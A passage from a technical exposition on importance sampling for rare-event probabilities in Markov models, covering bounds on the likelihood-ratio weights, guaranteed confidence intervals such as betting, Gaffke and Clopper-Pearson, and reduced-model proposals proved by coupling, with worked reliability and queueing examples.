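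For the machine, M is 1/4 and the true mean is 1/13 ≈ 0.077. We can test the candidate m = 0.1 with a constant stake of 2. A run that misses the target multiplies the capital by 1.2, and a direct run to failure multiplies it by 0.7. The logarithm of the capital rises by 0.019 per run on average, so the capital typically takes about 200 runs to reach 40, the threshold at the 95% level. With a stake of 4, which the rules also allow, the factors are 1.4 and 0.4, and the capital shrinks in the long run. The interval is valid for any allowed stake, but a poor stake makes it wider.

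Ville's inequality covers all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can look at the interval after every run and stop at any time. Doing this with Clopper-Pearson or normal-approximation intervals would invalidate them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence. Its intervals are somewhat wider than an interval for a single fixed N. With the default stakes of their simplest version, the half-width shrinks roughly like √(ln N/N) instead of 1/√N.

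The proof requires each weight to have mean p given the earlier runs, but the runs need not be independent. The analyst can therefore improve the proposal during the experiment. Each new proposal still gives an unbiased weight, so the bets stay fair as long as the same M bounds the weights from every proposal used.

Many older intervals, including Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, correspond to particular ways of betting (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas attribute part of the looseness of Hoeffding's interval to its betting game, in which the expected capital falls below 1 even when m is the true mean. They also give a version of the empirical Bernstein interval whose 95% half-width approaches 2.72·σ/√N for large samples, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The coefficient is 2.96 for Maurer and Pontil's interval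 and 1.96 for the normal approximation.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has closed the remaining gap to 1.96 for sample sizes fixed in advance. *STaR-Bets* (2025) adjusts the stakes during the experiment according to how much the capital must still grow to reach its target. Its intervals were narrow in practice, but Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, find that these intervals remain wider than the normal interval even in the limit of large N. Their own method sets each stake from the current capital, the number of runs left and the variance observed so far, imitating the best possible test for normally distributed data. They prove that the width of its interval approaches that of the normal interval when the observations are independent and identically distributed. The coverage guarantee holds at every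 N and, as in other betting methods, doesn't require independence.

An older proposal has also gained a proof. Gaffke suggested a test in 2005 but could not show that it was valid at every sample size, and Vlassis and Thomas proved this in 2026. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, describe the resulting interval. Cut a stick of length 1 at N uniformly random points, which gives N + 1 random shares D₀, D₁, …, D_N. The limits are quantiles of a randomly weighted average of the observed weights and one invented value:

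- The lower limit is the δ/2 quantile of D₁W₁ + … + D_N·W_N, where the invented value is 0.
- The upper limit is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of D₀M + D₁W₁ + … + D_N·W_N, where the invented value is M.

In this calculation, the observed weights are fixed and only the shares are random. The invented M stands for a large weight that the sample may have missed. When every weight is 0 or M, the result is exactly the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval, so the analyst loses nothing by not knowing this in advance. If the weights take only a few known values, the analyst can add up the shares for each value, as *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) does, to leave one random share per value.

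Ming and colleagues prove that this interval also approaches the normal interval's width. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 observations from a distribution concentrated around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.078, their 95% interval had an average width of 0.0109, compared with about 0.0097 for the normal approximation and 0.086 for Hoeffding's interval. Their interval was the shortest of the guaranteed intervals in every setting they tried. They also show that the underlying test is not the best possible, but for three or more observations the known improvement affects only exceptional samples. The proof requires independent runs, which betting does not, so the analyst cannot adapt the proposal as the runs proceed.

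The table compares upper limits, in units of 10⁻⁹, for the running example when the average weight equals the true value of 2. In the last two columns, the weights lie close to p, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Interval | Weights 0 or M, M = 10⁻⁸ | Weights 0 or M, M = 10⁻⁶ | Weights near p, M = 10⁻⁸ | Weights near p, M = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.14 | 15.6 | 2.14 | 15.6 |
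| Maurer and Pontil | 2.13 | 4.35 | 2.02 | 3.03 |
| Gaffke | 2.08 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 2.37 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 2.08 | 2.88 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

Gaffke's limit is close to the normal approximation in three of the four columns. In the last column it is 18% above the estimate, although the weights hardly vary, and no better formula could remove most of this excess.

### The limit that no method escapes

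Suppose that all N observed weights equal the same number x. The earlier argument with an altered distribution still applies, except that the rare value can now be no larger than M. If the weight is M with probability ε and x otherwise, its mean is x + ε(M − x), and all N draws equal x with probability (1 − ε)^N. As long as this probability exceeds δ, that is, for every ε below 1 − δ^(1/N), a valid upper limit for this sample cannot lie below that mean. Any valid upper limit U must therefore satisfy

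U ≥ x + (M − x)(1 − δ^(1/N)) ≈ x + M·ln(1/δ)/N,

where the approximation holds when x is small compared with M and N is large.

Ming and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for tests. When all weights are equal, Gaffke's one-sided upper limit equals the bound, and so does the betting limit if the player always bets the maximum. For samples that vary, *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that Gaffke's limit is the best among all valid limits that rank the possible samples in the same order.

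The result applies even to the proposal with zero variance, because an analyst who knows only that the weights are at most M cannot tell from the sample that every weight equals p. To bring the upper limit within 10% of p at the 95% level, the analyst needs about 30·(M − p)/p runs. With p = 2 × 10⁻⁹, this is 120 runs for M = 10⁻⁸, 15,000 for M = 10⁻⁶, and 15 billion for M = 1.

M must therefore be small compared with N·p, so proving only that it is finite helps little. M cannot be smaller than p, because the mean of the weights cannot exceed their maximum. A useful target is a small multiple of p, which requires the analyst to know roughly how rare the event is before simulating it.

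Lower limits do not have this problem. The player who bets that the weights are above m can stake at most 1/m, which does not depend on M, and neither does Gaffke's lower limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that both methods give valid lower limits for non-negative weights with no upper bound. If all the weights equal x, Gaffke's one-sided lower limit is x·δ^(1/N), which for 10,000 runs at the 95% level is only 0.03% below x. Markov's inequality gave a much looser lower limit of one twentieth of the estimate.

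### Defensive mixtures

There is a way to obtain a finite M for any system, without analysing it at all. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a fraction α of the runs from the nominal model and the rest from the chosen proposal. Owen and Zhou (2000) developed the idea in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*. Before each run, the simulator chooses the nominal model with probability α and the proposal with probability 1 − α. The probability of a run ω under this mixture is αP(ω) + (1 − α)P′(ω), so a run that reaches the target has weight

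W = P(ω)/(αP(ω) + (1 − α)P′(ω)) ≤ 1/α.

The simulator must compute each run's probability under both models, whichever one produced it. It must also choose between the models only once per run. If it mixed the two transition tables at every step, each step could multiply the weight by up to 1/α, and the weight could still grow without limit.

The mixture removes the infinite variance in the example from Barbot's thesis. With α = 0.1, a run whose original weight was r has the new weight r/(0.1·r + 0.9). This never exceeds 10, so an overlooked route to failure can no longer cause an unlimited error. With a good proposal, the estimate remains about as accurate as before, because the new weight is at most 1/(1 − α) times the old one. The second moment therefore rises by at most the same factor, which is an increase of about 11% for α = 0.1.

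But the bound M = 1/α is at least 1, and a guaranteed interval has to allow for weights that large. In the running example with α = 0.1, even if every observed weight equals p, the upper limit after 10,000 runs is at least 0.003, more than a million times p. Lowering the limit to 2p takes about ln(1/δ)/(α·p) runs, or 15 billion. Plain simulation, where M = 1, needs about 1.5 billion. Both sample sizes are of order 1/p, but the mixture's is ten times larger.

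A tighter formula would not remove this limitation of the mixture. Suppose the nominal model has a route to failure of probability q that the proposal never follows. The simulator then follows it only when it draws from the nominal model, with probability αq per run. If q is 0.01, the simulator will follow the route about ten times in 10,000 runs and will almost certainly find it. If q is 10⁻⁸, five times the rest of the failure probability, the expected number of visits is 10⁻⁵. Only the nominal runs can find a route that the proposal misses, and they are plain simulation, which is very unlikely to find one this rare in 10,000 runs.

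A mixture does better if its defensive part is a proposal with a smaller proved bound. If all weights under some proposal P″ are at most M″, a mixture that draws a fraction α of its runs from P″ has weights of at most M″/α, whatever the other part is. The analyst can therefore use an untested proposal for most of the runs and still have a guarantee, although the bound is larger than M″ by a factor of 1/α. It is hard to find a P″ for which M″ is provably close to p.

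## For which Markov models can a bound on the weights be proved directly?

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step. A run that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same cycle any number of times before it reaches the target, and each repetition multiplies the weight by the same number. If that number is above 1 for even one such cycle, no finite M exists. If it is never above 1, removing the cycles from a run cannot lower its weight, so the largest weight belongs to a run that visits no state twice. A finite chain has only finitely many such runs, so a finite M exists.

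The three-unit machine has a single cycle, from one broken unit to two and back. If the proposal gives breakage a probability b in both states, the cycle multiplies the weight by

(¼ · ¾)/(b(1 − b)) = 3/(16·b(1 − b)),

which is at most 1 exactly when b lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Within that range, M is the weight of the direct run, 1/(16b²), which falls from 1 under plain simulation to 1/9 at b = 3/4. Above 3/4 the weights have no upper bound, and above about 0.96 their variance is infinite as well. This includes the proposal with b = 0.99, whose intervals missed the true value so often.

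A computer can search for a bad cycle by running a shortest-path algorithm on the logarithms of the factors. But this requires storing every state, and a computer that can do that can usually solve the equations for p instead. For a model with too many states to store, the proof must rely on a property that all the cycles share.

### Failures and repairs

Reijsbergen and colleagues find such a property in systems whose components fail and are repaired. The system has d types of component, and the state is the number of broken components of each type. The system fails when a critical number of components of any one type are broken at once. A run begins with the first component failure, and p is the probability that the system fails before all components are working again.

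Their proposal is balanced failure biasing, a standard choice in reliability studies. When both failures and repairs are possible, it splits a probability of 1/2 equally among the component types that can fail and the other 1/2 equally among the possible repairs. When everything works, only failures are possible, and each type is equally likely to fail first. Since failures are rare under the nominal model, a failure step usually multiplies the weight by a small number. A repair step roughly doubles the weight, because an almost certain event now has probability 1/2.

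Repairs therefore raise the weight, but a repairer can only mend a component that failed earlier in the run. Reijsbergen and colleagues pair each repair with an earlier failure of the same type and require that, for every type,

(max λ / min λ*) · (max μ / min μ*) ≤ 1.

Here λ and μ are the nominal failure and repair rates, and λ* and μ* are the rates under the proposal, scaled so that the total rate out of each state is unchanged. Each pair then multiplies the weight by at most 1. Removing the pairs leaves only the failures that bring the system down, so M is the largest weight of any direct path, on which components of a single type fail one after another. This last step assumes that the remaining failures have factors no larger than those on the direct path, which has to be checked for each system.

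### The database benchmark

Reijsbergen and colleagues apply the argument to a distributed database, a long-standing test case in reliability. It has two processors, two sets of two disk controllers and six clusters of four disks, which makes nine types of component. The system fails when two components of the same type are broken. A disk fails on average once in 6,000 hours, and a processor or controller fails three times as often. Each type has its own repairer, who takes an hour on average to fix a component. The model is small enough to solve numerically, which gives p = 5.0285 × 10⁻⁴.

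The highest failure rate of any type is 6/6,000 = 1/1,000 per hour, and the repair rate is 1. Under the proposal, no single failure or repair has a rate below 1/18, because at least half of a total rate of 1 or more goes to at most nine possibilities. The left side of the condition is therefore at most

(18/1,000) · 18 = 0.324.

The paper prints 0.364, but both figures are below 1.

The direct path with the largest weight is the failure of both processors, or of both controllers in one set. The first failure has probability 1/7 under the nominal model and 1/9 under the proposal, and the second has probability 3/6,039 and 1/18. Hence

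M = (9/7) · (6/671) ≈ 0.0115,

which is about 23 times p.

The first failure must be treated separately because the condition does not cover the state in which every component works. This failure can multiply the weight by as much as 9/7, and if a repairer later mends that component while another is broken, the failure and repair together multiply the weight by about 2.5. We can still prove the bound by pairing failures and repairs differently. If we set aside the first and last failures of the run, the remaining failures are at least as numerous as the repairs, because the run ends with at least two broken components. Each of these failures multiplies the weight by at most 0.018 and each repair by at most 18 (in fact, by less than 2), so together they cannot raise it. The last failure always has a rate of 3/6,000, and the total rate out of the state before it is at least 6,039/6,000, so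 its factor is at most 6/671 and the bound holds.

The table gives sample 95% intervals in units of 10⁻⁴. The true value is 5.03 × 10⁻⁴. Reijsbergen and colleagues estimated each coverage from 10,000 repetitions, for sample sizes up to 10,000 runs.

| Runs | Normal approximation | Coverage | Hoeffding with M = 0.0115 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 to 0.31 | 0.43 | −49.2 to 49.5 | 1.00 |
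| 100 | 0.63 to 7.95 | 0.89 | −11.3 to 19.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 to 5.79 | 0.95 | −0.39 to 9.49 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 4.86 to 5.70 | 0.95 | 3.72 to 6.84 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 to 5.20 | – | 4.58 to 5.57 | – |

Coverage is low at ten runs because often none of them takes a direct path to failure. A simulated run takes such a path with probability 1/18, so the chance that none of the ten does is (17/18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56. Other runs can also reach failure, but their weights are tiny because they contain extra component failures, so without a direct run the interval is far too low. This accounts for nearly all the intervals that miss the true value.

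With 1,000 or more runs, Hoeffding's interval is about four times as wide as the normal approximation, so it needs roughly 15 times as many runs to reach the same width. Most of the extra width comes from Hoeffding's formula. With the same M and 100,000 runs, random rounding and the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval would give a half-width of about 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the normal approximation and 0.49 for Hoeffding.

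### Systems with more spares or frequent failures

The bound becomes less useful as the system gains spares. In *Efficient Simulation Techniques for Stochastic Model Checking*, Reijsbergen (2013) studied a version of the database with six processors, six controllers per set and twelve disks per cluster. This system fails when six components of one type are broken. Its model has 1.66 billion states, and the numerical solver he used ran out of memory on much smaller models.

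The pairing argument still applies and gives M ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. But p is now about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so M is about 1.8 million times p. The proposal gives each failure after the first a probability of 1/18, so every additional failure the system can survive makes direct paths 18 times rarer among the simulated runs. To estimate p within 10%, even the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval would need about 700 million runs, and plain simulation would need about 100 million times as many.

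Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation do not reveal this difficulty. Reijsbergen used the same proposal to estimate the long-run fraction of time that the enlarged system is down, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. After 800,000 runs, his 95% interval lay entirely below this value, with an upper end of 0.37 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The pair condition also requires failures to be much rarer than repairs. Alexopoulos and Shultes (1998), in *The Balanced Likelihood Ratio Method for Estimating Performance Measures*, tested a communications network that does not meet this requirement. It has 21 links with two components each, and four repairers. Each component fails at a rate of 0.03 per hour, and each repair proceeds at a rate of 0.4. Suppose that three links have one broken component each, and the proposal gives failures a total probability of one half. If a component in a fourth link then breaks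 and is repaired, the weight grows by a factor of about 1.24. This sequence can repeat indefinitely, so no finite M exists. In their experiment with ten million cycles of operation, balanced failure biasing gave an interval four times as wide as plain simulation did.

The bound on the weights also depends on each run of the database model ending once everything works again. If the question were whether the system fails within five weeks, runs would continue past that point. From the fully working state, the next event is certainly a failure, and a repair almost certainly follows. Balanced failure biasing makes the repair half as likely, so each such loop multiplies the weight by about 1.7 or 2.6, depending on the component. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, call such loops high-probability cycles and note that the proof of bounded relative error for balanced failure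 biasing applies only when there are none.

### Proposals with a bound of 1

Alexopoulos and Shultes had earlier used the pairing idea to design a proposal, which they call the balanced likelihood ratio method. The simulator keeps a list of the factors that earlier failures contributed to the weight. When a repair is possible, the simulator takes the most recent unused factor ℓ and gives the repair ℓ times its nominal probability. The failures receive the rest. If the repair happens, it multiplies the weight by 1/ℓ and cancels the earlier failure exactly. At the end of the run, only the factors of unrepaired failures remain. None of these exceeds 1 if the failures share their probability in proportion to their rates, so M = 1. (In systems whose failure rates differ widely, the simulator keeps a separate list for each order of magnitude.)

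Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama (2001) point out in *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* that, with this bound, the variance is never larger than in plain simulation. On the communications network, the method used a tenth as many cycles as plain simulation for the main part of the estimate and still gave a narrower interval.

For a guaranteed interval, however, a bound of M = 1 is no better than the bound for plain simulation. With 100,000 runs on the database, Hoeffding's interval then has a half-width of 43 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times p. The actual weights may be far smaller than 1, but the general proof does not show this.

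The machine example shows this gap. In state 1 a repair would end the run, so we can force a breakage, which has factor 1/4. The method then gives repair in state 2 a probability of ¼ · ¾ = 3/16, which is the zero-variance proposal. The method also gives the zero-variance proposal with 28 units, but with M = 1 no valid 95% upper limit can fall below 3 × 10⁻⁶ after a million runs.

Reijsbergen suggests another way to bound the weights but leaves it for further research. The simulator uses the proposal until the next step could push the weight above a chosen cap, then switches to the nominal probabilities, which keep the weight constant. This works for any model in which the analyst can bound how much a single step can increase the weight. But this method cannot give an M below 1 either, because every run starts with weight 1 and a cap below 1 would trigger the switch before the first step.

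### Random walks

For some random walks, a single formula gives a bound close to p. Let S_n be the sum of n independent steps with the same distribution and a negative mean. The run starts at 0 and reaches the target if S_n reaches level b or higher before it falls below a lower limit. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, studied this problem because the error probabilities of certain statistical tests have this form.

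His proposal uses exponential tilting, which makes upward steps more likely. It replaces the density f(x) of a step by e^(θx)·f(x)/m(θ), where m(θ) is the mean of e^(θX) for a nominal step X. A step of size X then contributes the factor m(θ)·e^(−θX), so a run that reaches the target after T steps has weight

W = m(θ)^T · e^(−θS_T).

Now choose the positive θ for which m(θ) = 1. The number of steps drops out of the formula, and a cycle contributes a factor of exactly 1 because it returns to the same height. Since S_T is at least b,

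W = e^(−θS_T) ≤ e^(−θb) = M.

If θ is larger than the value where m(θ) = 1, m(θ) exceeds 1 and long runs can have arbitrarily large weights. If θ is smaller but still positive, the weights stay bounded, but when b is high, the bound is larger than it is where m(θ) = 1. Siegmund proved that the θ with m(θ) = 1 is also asymptotically the best choice as b grows.

For this choice, Song and Fellouris (2025) assume in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Wrong Exit Probabilities over Combinatorially Many Rare Regions* that the steps have a negative mean and a positive chance of going up, and that m(θ) is finite for θ near 0. The last assumption excludes heavy upper tails. If the chance of a very large step falls only as a power of its size, m(θ) is infinite for every positive θ and no tilted distribution exists. Strictly, m(θ) must also return to 1 before it becomes infinite, which fails for a few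 light-tailed distributions.

The machine is a walk with steps of +1 and −1. Solving

¼e^θ + ¾e^(−θ) = 1

gives e^θ = 3, and tilting swaps the probabilities of breakage and repair. With three units, the run must climb two steps, so M = 3⁻² = 1/9, as before. With 28 units, M = 3⁻²⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is only 1.5 times p. Every hit has weight M, so the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 190 runs to come within 10% of p. Plain simulation would need about 4 × 10¹⁵.

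When the steps vary in size, a run usually overshoots b and its weight falls below M. The ratio p/M equals the probability of a hit under the proposal multiplied by the mean of e^(−θ·overshoot) over the hits. Under Siegmund's assumptions, this ratio does not shrink to 0 as b grows, so M stays within a constant multiple of p. For example, if the steps are normal with mean −1/2 and variance 1, θ = 1 and the proposal changes the mean to +1/2. With b = 20, M is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and p is a little over half of M if the lower limit is far away.

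In several dimensions, the walk may enter the target through many separate regions, each with its own best tilt. A mixture that chooses one of J tilts at random for each run still has bounded weights, but the bound is up to J times as large. Song and Fellouris consider problems in which 40 coordinates give more than 10¹² regions. They construct mixtures with far fewer tilts and prove them asymptotically efficient, but asymptotic efficiency does not by itself give a value of M.

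The cancellation also depends on the steps having the same distribution everywhere, a condition that two queues in series do not meet. Suppose customers arrive at rate 0.1 and each server works at rate 0.45, and the proposal swaps the arrival rate with the second server's rate. Start with one customer in the first queue and none in the second. A customer arrives, the first server finishes with one, and then the second server does, which returns the system to where it began. Under the proposal this cycle multiplies the weight by

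0.364 × 1.636 × 4.5 ≈ 2.7.

If the second server never idled, the three factors would multiply to 1. But the second server is idle during the first two steps, so the probabilities in those steps differ from the ones elsewhere, and the weights have no upper bound. A guaranteed interval for this system requires a different proposal and another way to prove a bound, such as the coupling method.

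## How does a smaller model supply the bound?

The zero-variance proposal uses μ(s), the probability of reaching the target from state s, for every state of the nominal model. Barbot and colleagues replace these unknown values with the target probabilities of a reduced model, a Markov chain small enough to solve numerically. If the reduced model overestimates the probabilities in the right way, every simulated run that reaches the target has the same weight, which equals the reduced model's target probability.

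### The proposal and its weights

A map f sends each state s of the nominal model to a state f(s) of the reduced model. The reduced model can be smaller because f can send many states to the same one. The reduced model has its own target and rejecting state and reaches one or the other with probability 1. Only s₊ maps to its target and only s₋ to its rejecting state. For every state x of the reduced model, the solver computes the probability μ•(x) of reaching the target from x and stores it in a table.

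In each state s where μ•(f(s)) is positive, the proposal is

P′(s,t) = P(s,t) · μ•(f(t))/μ•(f(s))

for every next state t other than s₋. This is the zero-variance formula with μ•(f(s)) in place of μ(s). These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the simulator gives whatever is left over to the rejecting state. That works only if they add up to at most 1, which means

Σ P(s,t) · μ•(f(t)) ≤ μ•(f(s)),

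where the sum runs over all next states t. In words, one step of the nominal model must not raise the value μ•(f(s)) on average. Barbot and colleagues require this one-step inequality at every state from which the reduced model can reach its target, and most of the work in applying the method goes into proving it.

Now take a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in the target. Each step contributes the factor P/P′ to the weight, and the product telescopes:

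W = [μ•(f(s₀))/μ•(f(s₁))] × … × [μ•(f(sₙ₋₁))/μ•(f(s₊))] = μ•(f(s₀)),

since μ• is 1 at the target. A run that ends in the rejecting state has weight 0. The weight bound is therefore M = μ•(f(s₀)), and every hit attains it. As with Siegmund's tilting, a cycle multiplies the weight by exactly 1, so repeating it cannot make the weight grow.

The mean weight is p, so a simulated run hits the target with probability p/M. It follows that p is at most M, and that

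E(W²) = M² · p/M = p·M and Var(W) = p·M − p².

This variance is about M times that of plain simulation when p is much smaller than M, and the ratio is even smaller when p is close to M. Since every hit has weight M, the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval is valid at every sample size.

Simulated runs also have to end. The proposal multiplies the nominal probability of an unfinished path s₀, …, sₙ by μ•(f(sₙ))/M, which is at most 1/M. The chance that a simulated run is still going after n steps is therefore at most 1/M times the chance under the nominal model, and it shrinks to 0 as n grows.

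During the simulation, the computer stores the table of μ• and the current state. At each step it lists the possible next states, looks up their images in the table and computes their probabilities. It never has to store the nominal model's full set of states.

### A chain small enough to check by hand

Consider a chain that starts in state 1 and moves up or down by one until it reaches the target, state 3, or the rejecting state, 0. It moves up with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.05 from state 2. Suppose the analyst can solve only a comparison chain that moves up with probability 0.1 from both states. Here the comparison chain plays the part of the reduced model. It has the same states as the nominal chain, so f leaves every state unchanged. Its target probabilities are

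μ•(1) = 8/728 = 1/91 ≈ 0.01099 and μ•(2) = 80/728 = 10/91 ≈ 0.1099.

The two sides of the one-step inequality are equal at state 1, because 0.1 × 10/91 = 1/91. At state 2, the left side is 0.05 + 0.95/91 ≈ 0.060, well below the right side, which is about 0.1099.

From state 1 the proposal moves up with probability 0.1 × 10 = 1. From state 2 it moves up with probability 0.05 × 9.1 = 0.455, down with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and to the rejecting state with the remaining probability 0.45. The direct run 1→2→3 has weight (0.1/1) × (0.05/0.455) = 1/91. A detour from 2 to 1 and back multiplies the weight by (0.95/0.095) × (0.1/1) = 1, as the proof requires.

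A simulated run succeeds with probability 0.455/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.5028, or 50.3%. Multiplying by the common weight gives

0.5028 × 0.010989 ≈ 0.005525.

Solving the nominal chain's own equations also gives p = 1/181. If 503 of 1,000 simulated runs succeed, the 95% interval is 0.00518 to 0.00587. The variance is 182 times smaller than in plain simulation, so about 380 runs are enough to come within 10% of p, compared with 69,000 for plain simulation.

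### Normalising the probabilities instead

The simulator does not have to send the leftover probability to the rejecting state. It can divide the probabilities in each state by their sum, which we call h(s), so that they add up to 1. Barbot analyses both variants in his thesis. With normalisation, each step from s contributes an extra factor h(s), and a hit has weight

W = M · h(s₀) · h(s₁) · … · h(sₙ₋₁).

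If the one-step inequality holds, no h(s) exceeds 1, so the weights can vary, but all lie between 0 and M. In the small chain, h(1) is 1 and h(2) is 0.55. Every simulated run now reaches the target. The direct run has weight 0.55·M ≈ 0.0060, and each detour multiplies the weight by 0.55. The variance is 22 times smaller than in the first variant.

The variance is at most p·M − p², because W² is at most M·W. Barbot's proof of this bound uses the formula for weights with only two values, which does not apply here.

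A smaller variance does not always give a shorter guaranteed interval. For the normalised variant, Barbot suggests Hoeffding's interval, which has a half-width of 0.00047 after 1,000 runs of the small chain. The first variant with the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval has a half-width of 0.00035. Normalising gives a shorter interval only with a method that uses the observed spread. Maurer and Pontil's interval, for example, has a half-width of about 0.00022.

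Another drawback of normalisation is that simulated runs can no longer enter the rejecting state. Suppose the nominal model cannot reach the target from a certain group of states, but the reduced model gives those states a positive μ•. A normalised run that enters the group may stay there forever, so the analyst has to rule this out separately.

If the one-step inequality fails in some states, the simulator can still normalise in those states and use the leftover rule elsewhere. Barbot and colleagues prove that the weight of a hit is then M multiplied by h(s) once for each visit to a state s where h(s) exceeds 1. M is now the smallest possible weight of a hit, and in general there is no largest. This happens in the small chain if the two roles are exchanged, so that the nominal chain moves up with probability 0.1 from both states and the comparison chain moves up with probability only 0.05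 from state 2. Then h(2) is 1.9. The direct run has weight 0.0105, each detour multiplies the weight by 1.9, and there is no limit on the number of detours. The estimate is still unbiased, but it no longer has a guaranteed confidence interval.

### Proving the inequality by matching transitions

The one-step inequality must hold at every state of the nominal model, but the method is meant for models with too many states to list. Modellers also usually want one proof that covers every system size.

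The reduced model must satisfy the inequality at every state, not just overstate the risk at the initial one. Barbot gives an example in which the system first moves to state A with a tiny probability ε and to state B otherwise. It fails from A with probability 1 − ε and from B with probability ε, so p = 2ε(1 − ε). A reduced model that merges A and B could reproduce p exactly by giving the merged state failure probability p. But the inequality at A requires that probability to be at least 1 − ε. M is then also at least 1 − ε, and simulated runs hit with probability about 2ε, hardly more often than in plain simulation. States that a reduced model merges should therefore have similar chances of failure.

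Barbot and colleagues replace the inequality with two conditions on individual transitions. For each state s, the modeller matches every possible next state t with a state g(t) of the reduced model. (The matching may differ from one s to another.) The conditions are:

- The reduced model moves from f(s) to any state x with the total probability of the nominal transitions matched to x.
- For every t, μ•(f(t)) is at most μ•(g(t)).

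The second condition compares two ways of arriving in the reduced model. One takes the nominal step first and then applies f, which gives f(t). The other applies f first and then takes the matching step in the reduced model, which gives g(t), and this state must be at least as close to failure. The inequality follows in one line:

Σ P(s,t)·μ•(f(t)) ≤ Σ P(s,t)·μ•(g(t)) = μ•(f(s)).

The last step uses the first condition and the fact that μ• at f(s) is the average of μ• over the reduced model's next states.

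In the small chain, the two models have different probabilities at state 2, so the first condition fails. Barbot's thesis relaxes it. The reduced model may give a transition a higher probability than the nominal model does if the transition leads to a state with a μ• no lower than the present one, and a lower probability if it leads to a state with a μ• no higher. He proves this by splitting transitions and adding self-loops, but there is a shorter algebraic proof when the matching pairs off all the transitions. Let the i-th transition have probability a in the nominal model and a• in the reduced model, where it leads to x. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1,

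Σ a·μ•(x) = μ•(f(s)) + Σ (a − a•)·(μ•(x) − μ•(f(s))),

with both sums over i. Under the relaxed condition no term in the last sum is positive. In the small chain, the comparison chain moves up from state 2 more often than the nominal chain and down less often, so the inequality holds there without any calculation.

An earlier version of the method, described in Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2011), *Echantillonnage préférentiel pour le model checking statistique*, did not use coupling. The modeller first writes down an intermediate chain with the same states as the nominal model, adding transitions that lead closer to failure and removing ones that lead away from it. The modeller then merges states of the intermediate chain, but only when they have identical probabilities of moving into each merged group. This merging is exact, so it introduces no error. For example, describing the three-unit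 machine by which units are broken gives eight states, and merging those with the same number of broken units gives the familiar four. M then equals p, so solving the reduced model gives the answer without simulation. The 2012 method drops the intermediate chain and allows inexact merging, provided the modeller can prove the second matching condition.

### Coupling

That condition compares values of μ•, and a coupling can establish such comparisons without computing the values. The coupling here is a joint chain of two copies of the reduced model. Its state is a pair (x, y), and each copy on its own moves exactly as the reduced model does. The modeller chooses how, if at all, the copies' moves depend on each other. The joint chain must stay within a chosen set of pairs, in which y is at the target whenever x is.

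If (x, y) belongs to the set, then μ•(x) ≤ μ•(y). To prove this, we start the joint chain at (x, y). Each copy ends in the target or the rejecting state with probability 1. Whenever the first copy ends in the target, the second does too, so the second is at least as likely to end there. Since each copy behaves like the reduced model, these probabilities are μ•(x) for the first copy and μ•(y) for the second.

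The usual way to link the copies is to let the same event happen in both. If one copy of the comparison chain starts in state 1 and the other in state 2, both move up or both move down at each step. The copy that started higher stays above the other until one of them finishes. The lower copy can therefore reach state 3 only after the higher one does, which proves that μ•(1) ≤ μ•(2).

### Two queues in series

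The same reasoning applies to a model in which p is hard to compute. Customers arrive at a first queue, move to a second after being served, and leave after being served there. Each step is an arrival with probability λ, a service at the first queue with probability ρ₁, or a service at the second with probability ρ₂, where λ + ρ₁ + ρ₂ = 1. A service at an empty queue changes nothing. The state (n₁, n₂) gives the number of customers in each queue. A run starts at (1, 0), reaches the target when n₁ + n₂ = N, and reaches the rejecting state when both queues are empty.

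Barbot and colleagues use a reduced model with the same rules and one exception. While the second queue holds R customers, the first server cannot pass anyone on. The second queue then never exceeds R, and the number of states is roughly R·N instead of N²/2. Customers whom the model holds back still have two services ahead of them, so the system empties more slowly and overflows more often. The map f preserves the total number of customers and moves any excess over R back to the first queue:

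f(n₁, n₂) = (n₁, n₂) if n₂ ≤ R, and (n₁ + n₂ − R, R) otherwise.

We match each event with the same event in the reduced model. The probabilities agree, so the first matching condition holds. For the second, we compare moving in the nominal model and then applying the map f with applying f first and then moving in the reduced model. The two nearly always lead to the same state. For instance, if the first server passes a customer on in state (n₁, R), the nominal model moves to (n₁ − 1, R + 1), which f sends back to (n₁, R). The reduced model stays at (n₁, R), so the results agree.

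The only difference arises when a customer leaves the second queue while it holds more than R. The nominal step followed by f gives

(n₁ + n₂ − 1 − R, R),

whereas f followed by the reduced model's step gives

(n₁ + n₂ − R, R − 1).

Both states contain n₁ + n₂ − 1 customers, but the second has one more in the first queue. The remaining step is to show that this makes an overflow at least as likely.

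Say that a state (m₁, m₂) lies below (n₁, n₂) if it has no more customers in total and no more in the first queue:

m₁ + m₂ ≤ n₁ + n₂ and m₁ ≤ n₁.

The coupling runs two copies of the reduced model, a lower one in state (m₁, m₂) and an upper one in state (n₁, n₂), and applies the same event to both. Each of the three events preserves the order.

- **Arrival.** Both first queues grow by one, so both inequalities survive.
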